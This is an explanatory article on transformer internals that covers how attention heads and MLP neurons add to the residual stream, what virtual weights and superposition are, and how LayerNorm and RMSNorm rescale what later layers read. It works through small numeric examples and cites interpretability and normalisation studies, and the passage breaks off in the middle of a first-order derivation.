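# How Added Components Change a Transformer's Later Layers: The Residual Stream and LayerNorm

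## What is the residual stream, and how do heads and neurons add to it?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands long. The transformer's layers run in sequence, and each one computes a new vector for each token from the current vectors and adds it to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. The residual stream is this running total, with one vector per token.

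Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this total the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The paper, from the AI company Anthropic, belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights how it arrives at its outputs. They preferred "residual stream" to the older word "embedding", partly because the vector at one token often holds information about other tokens. They trace the additive design back to highway networks and LSTMs, which predate transformers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a manual for constructing transformers by hand, explains that the name comes from this design, in which a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it.

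All later layers take their input from the same total, so adding a part to a model or removing one can change the input of everything after it.

### The parts of a current model

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a language model of 1.6 billion parameters that makes a convenient specimen, being recent, small and mostly conventional in layout. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. A table, the embedding matrix, holds a row of 2,048 numbers for each of them, and the row for a given token supplies the starting value of its stream. After that come 24 layers, each in two halves. The attention half carries information from one token to another. The other half, the multilayer perceptron or MLP (many papers write FFN, for feed-forward network), works on each token separately. If $x$ is the stream as it enters a layer, the two halves do this:

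$$h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{RMSNorm}(x))$$

$$x' = h + \text{MLP}(\text{RMSNorm}(h))$$

RMSNorm normalises the vector, dividing it by a measure of its size, before the layer uses it. A model that normalises at this point is called a pre-norm model. The $x$ and $h$ outside the brackets are the residual stream, which carries forward without being normalised, and the layer's output is added to it.

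After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the same layout for the Llama family of models, whose design many later models have copied.

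Attention heads and MLP neurons are the smallest parts that add their own vectors to the stream. A component is anything that adds a vector to the stream, whether a single neuron or a whole layer. A component's write is the vector it adds at one token, and its read is what it takes from the normalised stream through its input weights.

### How an attention head writes

OPEN-1B has 16 attention heads in every layer. At a given token, a head multiplies the normalised stream by one matrix to get a query. It uses a second matrix to get a key from that token and from each earlier token it can attend to. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, and a softmax turns these products into weights that sum to one. A third matrix produces a value vector for each token, and the head adds up these vectors in proportion to the weights. The result, $z$, has 128 numbers, so the output projection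 $W_O$ converts it to the 2,048 numbers needed to add it to the stream.

Textbooks usually present this last step as one operation for the whole layer. The model lays the 16 results end to end, which makes a row of 16 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, and multiplies the row by $W_O$. In that form the heads seem to merge into a single output. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the operation is identical to 16 separate additions, and the reason lies in how a row vector multiplies a matrix. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, put it in a way that is easy to picture: each number in the vector scales the matching row of the matrix, and the product is the sum of the scaled rows. The first 128 numbers of the long row come from head 1, so they scale rows 1 to 128 of $W_O$ and no others. Head 2 scales rows 129 to 256, and so on down. Cutting $W_O$ into one block of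 rows per head therefore gives

$$[z^{1}, z^{2}, \dots, z^{H}]\,W_O \;=\; z^{1}W_O^{1} + z^{2}W_O^{2} + \dots + z^{H}W_O^{H}.$$

Each term on the right is what one head adds to the residual stream. The two sides are exactly equal, but programmers use the left-hand form because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

This also works when $W_O$ is not square. Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in October 2026, has 32 heads of size 128 in each layer and a stream of 6,656 numbers, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). The heads in a layer together supply 4,096 numbers, and each head's block has 128 rows of length 6,656. Both models also let several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. This does not reduce the number of writes, because each head still has its own queries, attention weights and block of $W_O$.

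Papers differ in whether they treat the residual stream as a row vector or a column vector. *A Mathematical Framework* uses columns, so matrices multiply the stream from the left and each head's block of $W_O$ is a block of columns. The formulas above use rows, so each component writes a linear combination of rows of its output projection.

### How a neuron writes

An MLP has two steps. The first matrix, $W_1$, holds a set of input weights for each neuron. A neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the normalised stream and passes the answer through an activation function, a simple nonlinear curve. Out comes a single number, the neuron's activation. The second matrix, $W_2$, is the output projection of the MLP, and it has one row for each neuron. By the same rule as before, multiplying the list of activations by $W_2$ scales each row by its neuron's activation and adds up the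 rows:

$$\text{MLP output} \;=\; a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_m w_m,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ its row. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the MLP in this form and connect it with an earlier reading of the MLP as a memory: a neuron's input weights are a pattern to match, and its output row is the content that a match retrieves.

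The row $w_j$ does not change after training, so a neuron can write along only one line. The input text determines only how far the write goes along that line and in which direction. A head can write any combination of its 128 rows, which span at most 128 dimensions of the 2,048-dimensional space.

Most current models use a gated neuron, in a variant with the name SwiGLU. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the compact formula, with the stream as a column:

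$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\,]$$

Each SwiGLU neuron has two sets of input weights and takes two dot products. It passes one through SiLU, a smooth curve that is near zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, and multiplies the result by the other. The product is the activation, which can have either sign. The neuron still writes its activation times its row of $W_{\text{down}}$, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spell out in *Weight Patching*. They use this to transplant single neurons from a fine-tuned model into its base model. Each neuron consists of one column of the gate matrix, one column of the up matrix and one row of the down matrix.

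A layer of this design has seven weight matrices, four for attention and three for the MLP, but only the outputs of $W_O$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ are added to the residual stream. $W_{\text{down}}$ corresponds to $W_2$ in the older two-matrix notation, but the Muse Glimmer report uses $W_2$ for the up matrix and $W_3$ for the MLP's output projection.

### The full sum

Putting the pieces together gives the stream at any token after $L$ layers:

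$$x_L \;=\; e \;+\; \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h} z^{l,h}\,W_O^{l,h} \;+\; \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j} a_{l,j}\,w_{l,j} \;+\; \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(b_O^{l} + b_2^{l}\right)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, the double sums run over every head and every neuron in every layer, and the $b$ terms are output biases, constant vectors that some models add after each output projection. OPEN-1B and the Llama models have no biases, so their last sum is empty. OPEN-1B normalises the embedding before the first layer, so its $e$ is the normalised vector. Older models such as GPT-2 add a second starting vector that encodes the token's position. Most models now use rotary position encoding, which handles position inside the attention heads and adds no position vector to the stream.

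For OPEN-1B, the sum at each token consists of one embedding, 384 head writes and 135,168 neuron writes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the same decomposition as a proposition about pre-norm models in general. The stream is its initial state plus all earlier updates, and every component reads from it. Ferrando and colleagues extend the decomposition to the output. If the final normalisation is ignored, each term can be multiplied separately by the unembedding matrix to show how much each component raised or lowered the score of a given next token.

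Suppose the residual stream has only four numbers, so we can follow the arithmetic by hand. A token starts with the embedding (2, 0, 0, −2), and a head in the first layer writes (0, 2, −2, 0). We then add a neuron to the model whose output row is (1, −1, 1, −1) and whose activation at this token is 2.

| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0, 0, −2) |
| Write of the head | (0, 2, −2, 0) |
| Stream without the added neuron, $r$ | (2, 2, −2, −2) |
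| Write of the added neuron, $c$ | (2, −2, 2, −2) |
| Stream with the added neuron, $r + c$ | (4, 0, 0, −4) |

Some of the newest large models no longer use a plain sum. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares ordinary residual addition, which gives each update a fixed coefficient of one, with two alternatives. Attention residuals replace that coefficient with weights that the model calculates from the content, and hyper-connections carry several streams in parallel and mix them between layers. Kimi K3, a model with 93 layers and a width of 7,168, uses attention residuals. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes its layers as divided into eight blocks. Before an attention or MLP step, the model takes a weighted sum of up to nine vectors: the embedding, a summary of each finished block, and the partial sum of the current block. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a form of hyper-connections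 that constrains the mixing matrix to keep the signal stable over many layers. The matrix can have no negative entries, and each row and column must sum to one.

A component in such a model still produces a vector from its output projection, but later layers may receive that vector scaled by a factor other than one, or split over several streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. OPEN-1B and the Llama models use the plain sum, as does the four-number example.

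### Persistence, cancellation and virtual weights

A coefficient of one means that a write from layer 1 is still in the sum at full strength when layer 24 reads it, without any layer having to pass it on. Only a later component that writes the opposite can remove it. Elhage and colleagues therefore compare the stream's dimensions to memory, and they saw hints that some components perform "memory management". Certain neurons had output weights that pointed almost exactly opposite to their input weights, so they subtracted whatever they detected. Certain heads attended mainly to the current token and wrote back roughly the negative of what they had read. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that such a component might delete information always or only under some condition.

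In the four-number example, the neuron deletes what the head wrote. It cancels the head's values in the two middle places and doubles the embedding's values in the two outer places, so the stream becomes (4, 0, 0, −4), exactly twice the embedding. A later layer cannot detect from this total that the head wrote anything.

Any later component can read any earlier write, however many layers lie between them. Suppose an earlier neuron has activation $a_j$ and output row $w_j$, and a later neuron has input weights $u_k$. The later neuron takes the dot product of $u_k$ with the whole residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, this equals the sum of the dot products with each write, and the earlier neuron contributes $a_j\,(w_j \cdot u_k)$, apart from the division introduced by normalisation. Elhage and colleagues call $w_j \cdot u_k$ a virtual weight. It depends only on the model's weights,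 and although the model doesn't store it, the two neurons act as if they were directly connected with that weight. Between whole layers, the virtual weights form a matrix, the output weights of the earlier layer times the input weights of the later one. A later head has three such matrices, one each for its queries, keys and values, so an earlier write can change both which tokens the head attends to and what it reads from them.

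A later neuron with input weights (0, 1, −1, 0), which match the head's write, reads 2 + 2 = 4 from $r$, all of it due to the head. Its virtual weight from the added neuron is (1, −1, 1, −1) · (0, 1, −1, 0) = −2. With an activation of 2, the added neuron contributes −4, which reduces the reading to zero. A different later neuron, with input weights (1, 1, 0, 0), has a virtual weight of 1 − 1 = 0 from the added neuron. It reads 4 from both $r$ and $r + c$, so the added neuron does not affect it through the sum alone.

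To find out how many virtual weights matter in a real model, Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, examined every MLP neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They split the attention output into single rows of $W_O$, a finer division than heads, so that they could treat the stream as a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its activation. Most of the dot products between a neuron's input weights and these earlier vectors were close to zero. For each neuron, they then ranked the earlier components by the squared virtual weight times the variance of the component's activation. They left the top few per cent unchanged and set the rest to their average values.

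With 5% of the earlier components left intact, the reduced input still separated cases where a neuron was clearly active from the rest. It scored above 0.9 in most layers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A random 25% of components scored lower, at roughly 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, large and extra-large, ranking components by virtual weight alone worked nearly as well as the full method. The layers just before a neuron supplied a disproportionately large share of its important inputs.

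Knittel and Pfister also applied the restriction in all MLPs at once, so errors could build up from layer to layer. The models then needed more of their connections. Targeted selection lost its advantage over a cruder ranking with between 10% and 5% of connections kept for the two smaller GPT-2 models, near 15% for the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% for Qwen, whose gated neurons read the stream twice.

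This is fairly good evidence that virtual weights describe something real, at least in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The same percentages may not hold for models a thousand times larger. The tests on single neurons also kept the normalisation's divisor at its value in the unaltered run, so the 5% figure applies only to dot products. The tests don't show how the other 95% affect a neuron by changing the divisor.

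### More neurons than dimensions

If each component had its own set of dimensions, none would disturb another. *The Transformer Cookbook* builds its transformers that way. One layer writes a value to each coordinate of the stream, once, and all later layers can read it, like a variable in a short program. Trained models have too few dimensions for this. OPEN-1B has 5,632 neurons in each of 24 layers and a stream of 2,048 dimensions, which comes to 66 neurons per dimension. Muse Glimmer has 19,968 neurons in each of 52 layers, about 1.04 million in total, or 156 per dimension. Heads add to the crowding, since the 16 heads in just one of OPEN-1B's 24 layers, at 128 dimensions each, could fill the entire stream.

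Elhage and colleagues describe how crowded the residual stream is at layer 25 of a 50-layer model. Each layer usually had four neurons per stream dimension at the time, so the layers before that point contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Those neurons must all pass their results through the stream to equally many neurons in later layers. In large models, the embeddings and unembeddings are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other uses. But a space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, so 135,168 output rows must include some that overlap. A component that reads one write therefore picks up some of the others. Researchers call this sharing of dimensions by a larger number of signals superposition.

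This does less damage than it might, because two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. But with so many neurons, the small overlaps add up. If all the output rows in OPEN-1B were random and equally long, and all neurons were equally active, a reader that lined up with one row would get its signal plus about eight times as much noise from the rest (the square root of 66). With one neuron in twenty active, the noise would still be nearly twice the signal. Since real models work, their directions can't be random like this. Training must have arranged the rows so that neurons active together mostly interfere little with each other, or so that several of them write the same thing and produce a stronger signal than one row would. Knittel and Pfister's finding that so few connections carry most of a neuron's input is consistent with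 a learned arrangement, though their experiment doesn't show how it comes about.

Overlap also means that no single coordinate of the stream is special. Elhage and colleagues note that, in their simplified models without normalisation, one could rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. In the four-number example, the first coordinate has no meaning of its own. The effect of a write depends on its direction relative to the input weights of whatever reads it.

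### A linear sum of nonlinear terms

Heads and neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, but each output depends nonlinearly on the earlier ones. A head computes its attention weights with a softmax, a neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, and both read a normalised stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* writes each layer's update as a function of the stream it reads, which already contains all the earlier updates. The full sum therefore describes one run of the model on one text exactly. Subtracting a term doesn't give the total the model would have produced without that term, because the later terms would have changed too.

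Where all the nonlinear steps are absent, the dependence can itself be written as a sum. Ferrando and colleagues work through a model with two attention layers, each reduced to a single matrix, $W^1$ and $W^2$, which stands for everything the layer does to a vector. With $U$ for the unembedding, the output is

$$xU + xW^{1}U + xW^{2}U + xW^{1}W^{2}U.$$

The first term is the embedding passed straight to the output. The second and third are the first and second layers each acting on the embedding alone, and the fourth is the second layer acting on the first layer's output. The second term is therefore the first layer's direct effect, the part of its influence that passes through no later head or MLP, and the fourth is its effect through the second layer. Elhage and colleagues get a similar expansion for real attention heads by recording the attention weights in one run and holding them fixed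 in a second, which makes the output a linear function of the tokens. They could not extend the method through MLPs because the activation function is nonlinear, and MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

The later neuron with input weights (0, 1, −1, 0) is a small example of the difference. Before the addition, its input was positive and it wrote something to the stream. Afterwards its input is zero, so with a typical activation function its activation is also zero and it writes nothing. The final streams with and without the added neuron therefore differ by $c$ minus the missing write, plus any changes that the layers after it make in response to both.

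## What does LayerNorm do to the sum?

In a pre-norm model, each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, while the stream stays unnormalised. OPEN-1B makes 49 of these copies for every token, two in each of its 24 layers and one for the unembedding. All 16 heads in a layer read the same copy.

*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced LayerNorm to speed up training. Unlike the earlier batch normalisation, LayerNorm does not average over many training examples. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) dropped one of LayerNorm's steps to get RMSNorm, which most current language models use.

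### The steps

Let $x$ be the stream at one token, a vector of $d$ numbers. LayerNorm does the following:

1. Compute the mean of the numbers, $\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i$.
2. Subtract $\mu$ from every number. This step is called centring.
3. Compute the standard deviation, $\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}$.
4. Divide every centred number by $\sigma$.
5. Multiply each result by a learned number, its gain, and add another learned number, its bias.

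With $\gamma$ for the vector of gains, $\beta$ for the vector of biases and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the whole operation is

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

RMSNorm leaves out the centring and the bias, and divides by the root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sigma}\odot\gamma, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

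In both cases, $\sigma$ is the scale, the number by which the operation divides the stream. If the mean of $x$ is zero, the two scales are equal. Implementations also add a tiny constant, epsilon, under the square root to avoid dividing by zero.

In the four-number example, the stream before the extra neuron joins is $r$ = (2, 2, −2, −2). Its mean is 0 and all its entries are 2 away from the mean, so $\sigma$ = 2. Leaving out gain, bias and epsilon, both operations turn it into (1, 1, −1, −1). They give different results if some component adds the same number to every entry:

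| | $r$ | $r$ + (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (2, 2, −2, −2) | (3, 3, −1, −1) |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| LayerNorm's scale | 2 | 2 |
| LayerNorm's result | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| RMSNorm's scale | 2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| RMSNorm's result | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1.34, 1.34, −0.45, −0.45) |

LayerNorm's centring step completely removes the added (1, 1, 1, 1), so the addition doesn't affect any later layer. Under RMSNorm, the addition stays in the vector and increases the divisor. The later neuron with input weights (0, 1, −1, 0) has a dot product of zero with the addition, but its reading still drops from 2 to 1.79 because the divisor is larger.

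### A separate scale for every token

LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute the scale $\sigma$ from one token's vector alone. A write at one token changes the scale only at that token, unless a later attention head carries the change to another. The scale also differs from layer to layer because each layer changes the stream. For a text of 1,000 tokens, OPEN-1B computes 49,000 scales.

Unlike LayerNorm, batch normalisation computes a separate mean and variance for each coordinate, over many training examples. A model with a stream of 2,048 numbers would have 2,048 of each at every normalisation. These values stay fixed after training. *Batch Normalization* (2015) explains that the operation then becomes a fixed linear transform of each coordinate, which its own gain and bias can absorb. LayerNorm stores no fixed mean or variance. Ba and colleagues designed it to perform the same computation in training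 and in use, partly so that it would work on a single example and on sequences of any length.

A learned gain and bias can undo batch normalisation. If the gain equals a coordinate's standard deviation and the bias equals its mean, the coordinate comes out unchanged. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, point out that the gain and bias can't restore what LayerNorm removes from the copy. LayerNorm computes a new mean and $\sigma$ for every vector, while the gain and bias are the same for all vectors.

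### What the neighbouring weights can absorb

Most of LayerNorm is linear, and a linear step next to a weight matrix can merge with that matrix. Researchers call this folding. It changes the stored weights but not the model's outputs.

The gain and bias fold into the layer that reads the copy. Write $\hat{x}$ for the centred and divided vector, and let the reading layer have weights $W$ and bias $b$. Then

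$$(\hat{x}\odot\gamma+\beta)\,W+b \;=\; \hat{x}\,(\text{diag}(\gamma)\,W)+(\beta W+b).$$

The first bracket on the right is $W$ with each row multiplied by the corresponding gain. The second bracket is a new constant bias. For example, with gains of (1, 2, 1, 1), a neuron with input weights (0, 1, −1, 0) behaves exactly like one with input weights (0, 2, −1, 0) and no gain.

Centring has to be folded into the components that write to the stream, because the model needs the centred vector to compute $\sigma$. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for pre-norm transformers. The argument starts from the fact that adding the same number to every entry of the stream doesn't change LayerNorm's output. In a pre-norm model every read goes through LayerNorm, so the mean of the stream has no effect and can be set to zero.

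To keep the sum's mean at zero, Jiang and colleagues subtract the mean from each starting vector and from everything a layer can add. Each head or neuron adds a combination of the rows of its output projection, so it is enough to subtract each row's mean from that row and do the same for any output bias. Every added vector then has mean zero, and so does the sum, so RMSNorm gives the same result as LayerNorm and can replace it. For instance, a neuron in a LayerNorm model with output row (2, 0, 2, 0) can have the row (1, −1, 1, −1) instead, without changing what LayerNorm passes to any later layer.

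The converted model has one more redundancy, because the entries of each vector in the stream sum to zero and the last entry can be computed from the others. Jiang and colleagues used this to drop one dimension from the stream, so a LayerNorm model of width $d$ is equivalent to a model of width $d-1$ with a slightly modified RMSNorm. They measured reductions of 1% to 10% in training and inference time.

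*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other kinds of network. Its algorithm traces each vector through the network and checks whether the layers that produced it can guarantee a mean of zero. A linear layer with centred weights can, and adding two zero-mean vectors keeps the mean at zero. A softmax or a ReLU just before the normalisation breaks this guarantee. The algorithm could fold every LayerNorm in GPT-2, BERT, ViT, Phi, BLOOM and OPT. On one A100 GPU, the five language models ran 2% to 12% faster with identical outputs. The equivalence can fail during training in models that use dropout, which sets random entries of a vector to zero and so shifts its mean.

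Folding cannot remove the division by $\sigma$. Doubling the input to a fixed matrix doubles the output, but LayerNorm turns both $r$ and $2r$ = (4, 4, −4, −4), whose scale is 4, into (1, 1, −1, −1). The model has to compute the division each time it runs, which *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) identifies as the difference from batch normalisation. After folding, only the division by $\sigma$ remains of either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, so *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) treats the two as equivalent.

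This remaining step is simpler than most nonlinear operations, because it divides the entire vector by a single number. For a given $\sigma$, the normalised copy is still a sum with one term per write. In the example, $r$ is the embedding (2, 0, 0, −2) plus the head's write (0, 2, −2, 0), and its normalised copy is

$$\frac{(2,0,0,-2)}{2}+\frac{(0,2,-2,0)}{2} = (1,0,0,-1)+(0,1,-1,0) = (1,1,-1,-1).$$

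Each numerator comes from one component, but the 2 in the denominators depends on both writes together. The dot products from the previous section, including those with virtual weights, therefore stay valid in a model with normalisation if we fold the weights first and divide each product by $\sigma$. Because $\sigma$ depends on all the writes, a change to one component can affect how a layer reads all the others.

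### The geometry

After the division, the squared entries average 1. The squares of all $d$ entries therefore sum to $d$, so the vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, whatever its length was before. RMSNorm without its gain rescales each vector to lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ around the origin, without changing its direction. According to *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024), epsilon makes the length slightly less than $\sqrt{d}$, but the gap is negligible when epsilon is small compared with $\sigma^2$.

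LayerNorm first removes a direction. The mean of a vector is, up to a constant, its dot product with the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), so subtracting the mean from every entry deletes the part of the vector that lies along all-ones. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes LayerNorm as two projections, one onto the set of vectors whose entries sum to zero and another onto the sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ inside that set. In symbols, with $P$ for the removal of the all-ones part,

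$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{Px}{\lVert Px\rVert}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

If every write to the stream doubled, including the embedding, each component of a pre-norm model would therefore receive the same normalised copy as before. Doubling a layer's input weights, however, doubles their output, because a transformer applies them after LayerNorm. Ba and colleagues had placed LayerNorm after the weights, and they noted that normalising only the input removes the protection against rescaled weights.

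The gain stretches the sphere along the coordinate axes into an ellipsoid, unless all the gains have the same absolute value. The gain can therefore change a vector's direction, although the division can't. A LayerNorm bias moves the ellipsoid's centre away from the origin, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, tracked the cosine similarity between different tokens' vectors in models of 350 million parameters. RMSNorm's division doesn't change these similarities, but the full normalisation, including the gain, lowered the similarity of tokens far apart in the text and widened the difference in similarity between near and distant tokens. Folding the gain into the reading layer moves this change of direction into that layer's weights and leaves a plain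 sphere.

The unembedding's input also lies on a sphere. A linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, so a model's scores for the next token always lie on an ellipsoid determined by its weights. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses this ellipsoid as a signature of the model. In OPEN-1B, each set of scores contains 128,256 numbers, but the surface they lie on has at most 2,047 dimensions.

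Vectors in the residual stream vary a great deal in length before normalisation. In the first version of their paper on LayerNorm's geometry, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, the vectors had an average length of 12 and a maximum of 549. After the normalisation that precedes attention, the average was 29 and the maximum 46. The remaining variation comes from the gain, which also shrinks the vectors. Without it, they would all have a length of 64, the square root of the model's width of 4,096. In GPT-2 XL, the average length fell from 237 to 21 and the maximum from 7,186 to 37.

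### Does the all-ones direction matter in trained models?

The all-ones direction isn't obviously special. Gupta and colleagues found no justification in the literature for removing it, and reasoned that doing so would make sense only if the streams of trained models had a large component along it. The seven models can be checked directly for this component. If a model's stream is at right angles to the all-ones direction, LayerNorm has nothing to remove.

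In six of the models, the average angle between the stream and the all-ones vector was within about 1.3 degrees of 90. Four of these use LayerNorm, and the other two, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, use RMSNorm. Llama-3-8B came closest to 90, at 90.01 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.15. A random vector of the same width would typically be off by about 0.9 degrees, so Llama-3-8B's streams have a smaller component along the all-ones vector than random vectors would. The exception was GPT-2 XL, at 101.5 degrees.

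These angles determine the error from replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm without adjusting any weights. The share of a vector's length along all-ones is the cosine of the angle. At 88.7 degrees, the furthest from 90 among the six, the share is about 2%, and the two scales differ by less than 0.03%. For GPT-2 XL the share is 20%, so RMSNorm's scale would be 2% larger. The part along all-ones would also remain in the copy and pass into later layers, whose weights were never trained to handle it. The replacement is nearly harmless at angles close to 90 degrees, but the folding method of Jiang and colleagues is exact at any angle, including GPT-2 XL's.

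We can't tell from the angles in finished models whether centring helps during training, so Gupta and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-style models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair were identical except that one used LayerNorm and the other RMSNorm. At every checkpoint they examined, the angle to the all-ones vector averaged 90 degrees in both, and the angles to two randomly chosen vectors looked much the same. They concluded that centring is redundant in training as well as in use, and recommended RMSNorm.

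The vectors' right angles to the all-ones vector are weaker evidence on this point, since centring could affect training without changing the average angle. Guo and colleagues report some signs that it does affect training. In their small image classifiers, the length of the last layer's input stayed within a narrower range with LayerNorm than with RMSNorm. A small translation transformer also performed better with LayerNorm, and a text classifier trained more steadily. On a larger image task, the two performed about equally, with 57.3% accuracy for LayerNorm and 57.1% for RMSNorm.

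When Zhang and Sennrich introduced RMSNorm, they found little difference in quality between it and LayerNorm. On two English–German test sets, a recurrent translation model scored 22.4 and 23.7 BLEU with RMSNorm, against 22.6 and 23.6 with LayerNorm (higher is better). With RMSNorm, 1,000 training steps took 501 seconds instead of 665, and the time saved across all their models ranged from 7% to 64%. The success of the Llama models, which use RMSNorm, strongly suggests that large language models don't need centring, though centring might still make some smaller networks easier to train.

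## How does one added component change what later layers read?

When a component adds a write $c$ to the residual stream, later layers read $c$ to the extent that their input weights overlap with it. The write usually also changes the scale $\sigma$, and this rescaling makes later layers read all the other writes more weakly or more strongly than before. A neuron whose input weights are at right angles to $c$ does not read $c$, but the rescaling still affects it.

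### The exact change

Let $r$ be the stream without the added component, $\sigma_r$ its scale and $\hat{x}$ its normalised copy. $P$ stands for subtracting the mean, and gain, bias and epsilon are left out. Because $P$ is linear, $P(r+c) = Pr + Pc$, and $Pr$ is the same as $\sigma_r\hat{x}$. Dividing by the new scale gives

$$\text{LN}(r+c) \;=\; \frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_{r+c}}\,\hat{x} \;+\; \frac{Pc}{\sigma_{r+c}}.$$

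The term with $Pc$ is the write itself, centred and divided by the new scale. The term with $\hat{x}$ is the old normalised copy multiplied by the ratio of the two scales, which is the rescaling. The new scale follows from multiplying out the square:

$$\sigma_{r+c}^2 \;=\; \sigma_r^2 \;+\; \frac{2\sigma_r\,(\hat{x}\cdot c)}{d} \;+\; \sigma_c^2,$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $c$. A write that points partly the same way as the stream raises the scale. A write that points against it can lower the scale, and later layers then read everything else more strongly. For RMSNorm, the formulas hold without $P$ and with root mean squares in place of standard deviations.

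Suppose two later readers in the four-number example have input weights $w$ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/4 and $u$ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/4. The added neuron writes $c$ = (2, −2, 2, −2), which is perpendicular to $w$ and parallel to $u$.

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (2, 2, −2, −2) | (4, 0, 0, −4) |
| Scale | 2 | √8 ≈ 2.83 |
| Normalised copy | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) |
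| Reading of $w$ | 1 | 0.707 |
| Reading of $u$ | 0 | 0.707 |

The reading of $w$ falls by 29% entirely because of the rescaling, since $c$ contributes nothing to it directly. The reading of $u$ comes entirely from $c$, since the stream contributed nothing to it before $c$ was added. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) derive the same split for any change to the stream before the final normalisation. They call the added contribution direct and the effect of rescaling indirect, and note that the indirect part can be nonzero even when the change is at right angles to the direction used to compute the output.

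If a centred write is at right angles to the stream and $t$ times as long as the centred stream, the scale grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+t^2}$. This weakens all other readings by 0.5% when the write is a tenth as long as the stream, by 11% when it is half as long, and by 29% when the two are equally long, as in the example.

The same added component can also have different effects at different tokens, because each token has its own LayerNorm scale, $\sigma$. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, tested this in 45 transformers of 4,051 parameters each. The training text consisted of groups of three symbols, a "parent" and two "children", each with a plus or minus value. A child usually shared its parent's value, so two children that agreed gave twice as much evidence about the parent, in log-odds, as one. In the trained models,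 the stream's component in the direction of the evidence was about the same size after one child as after two that agreed. But $\sigma$ was smaller after two, so the final LayerNorm amplified that component more.

Mohammadpour and Franke added the same vector to the stream after one child and after two. It shifted the log-odds more after two children, and the ratio of the two shifts was close to the ratio of the two scales. In contexts where they had withheld such pairs during training, the stream shrank only 67% as much, and the models underestimated the evidence from two children. These models are far too small to show how common this is in language models, but the experiment confirms that $1/\sigma$ multiplies the effect of a write, as the formula predicts.

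### The change from a small write

For small writes there is a simpler formula, the first-order approximation, which keeps only the part of the change that is proportional to $c$. *KiteNorm* (2026) derives its main ingredient, the derivative of the scale. A small write changes $\sigma$ by approximately $(\hat{x}\cdot c)/d$. Putting this into the exact formula and dropping everything of order $c^2$ leaves

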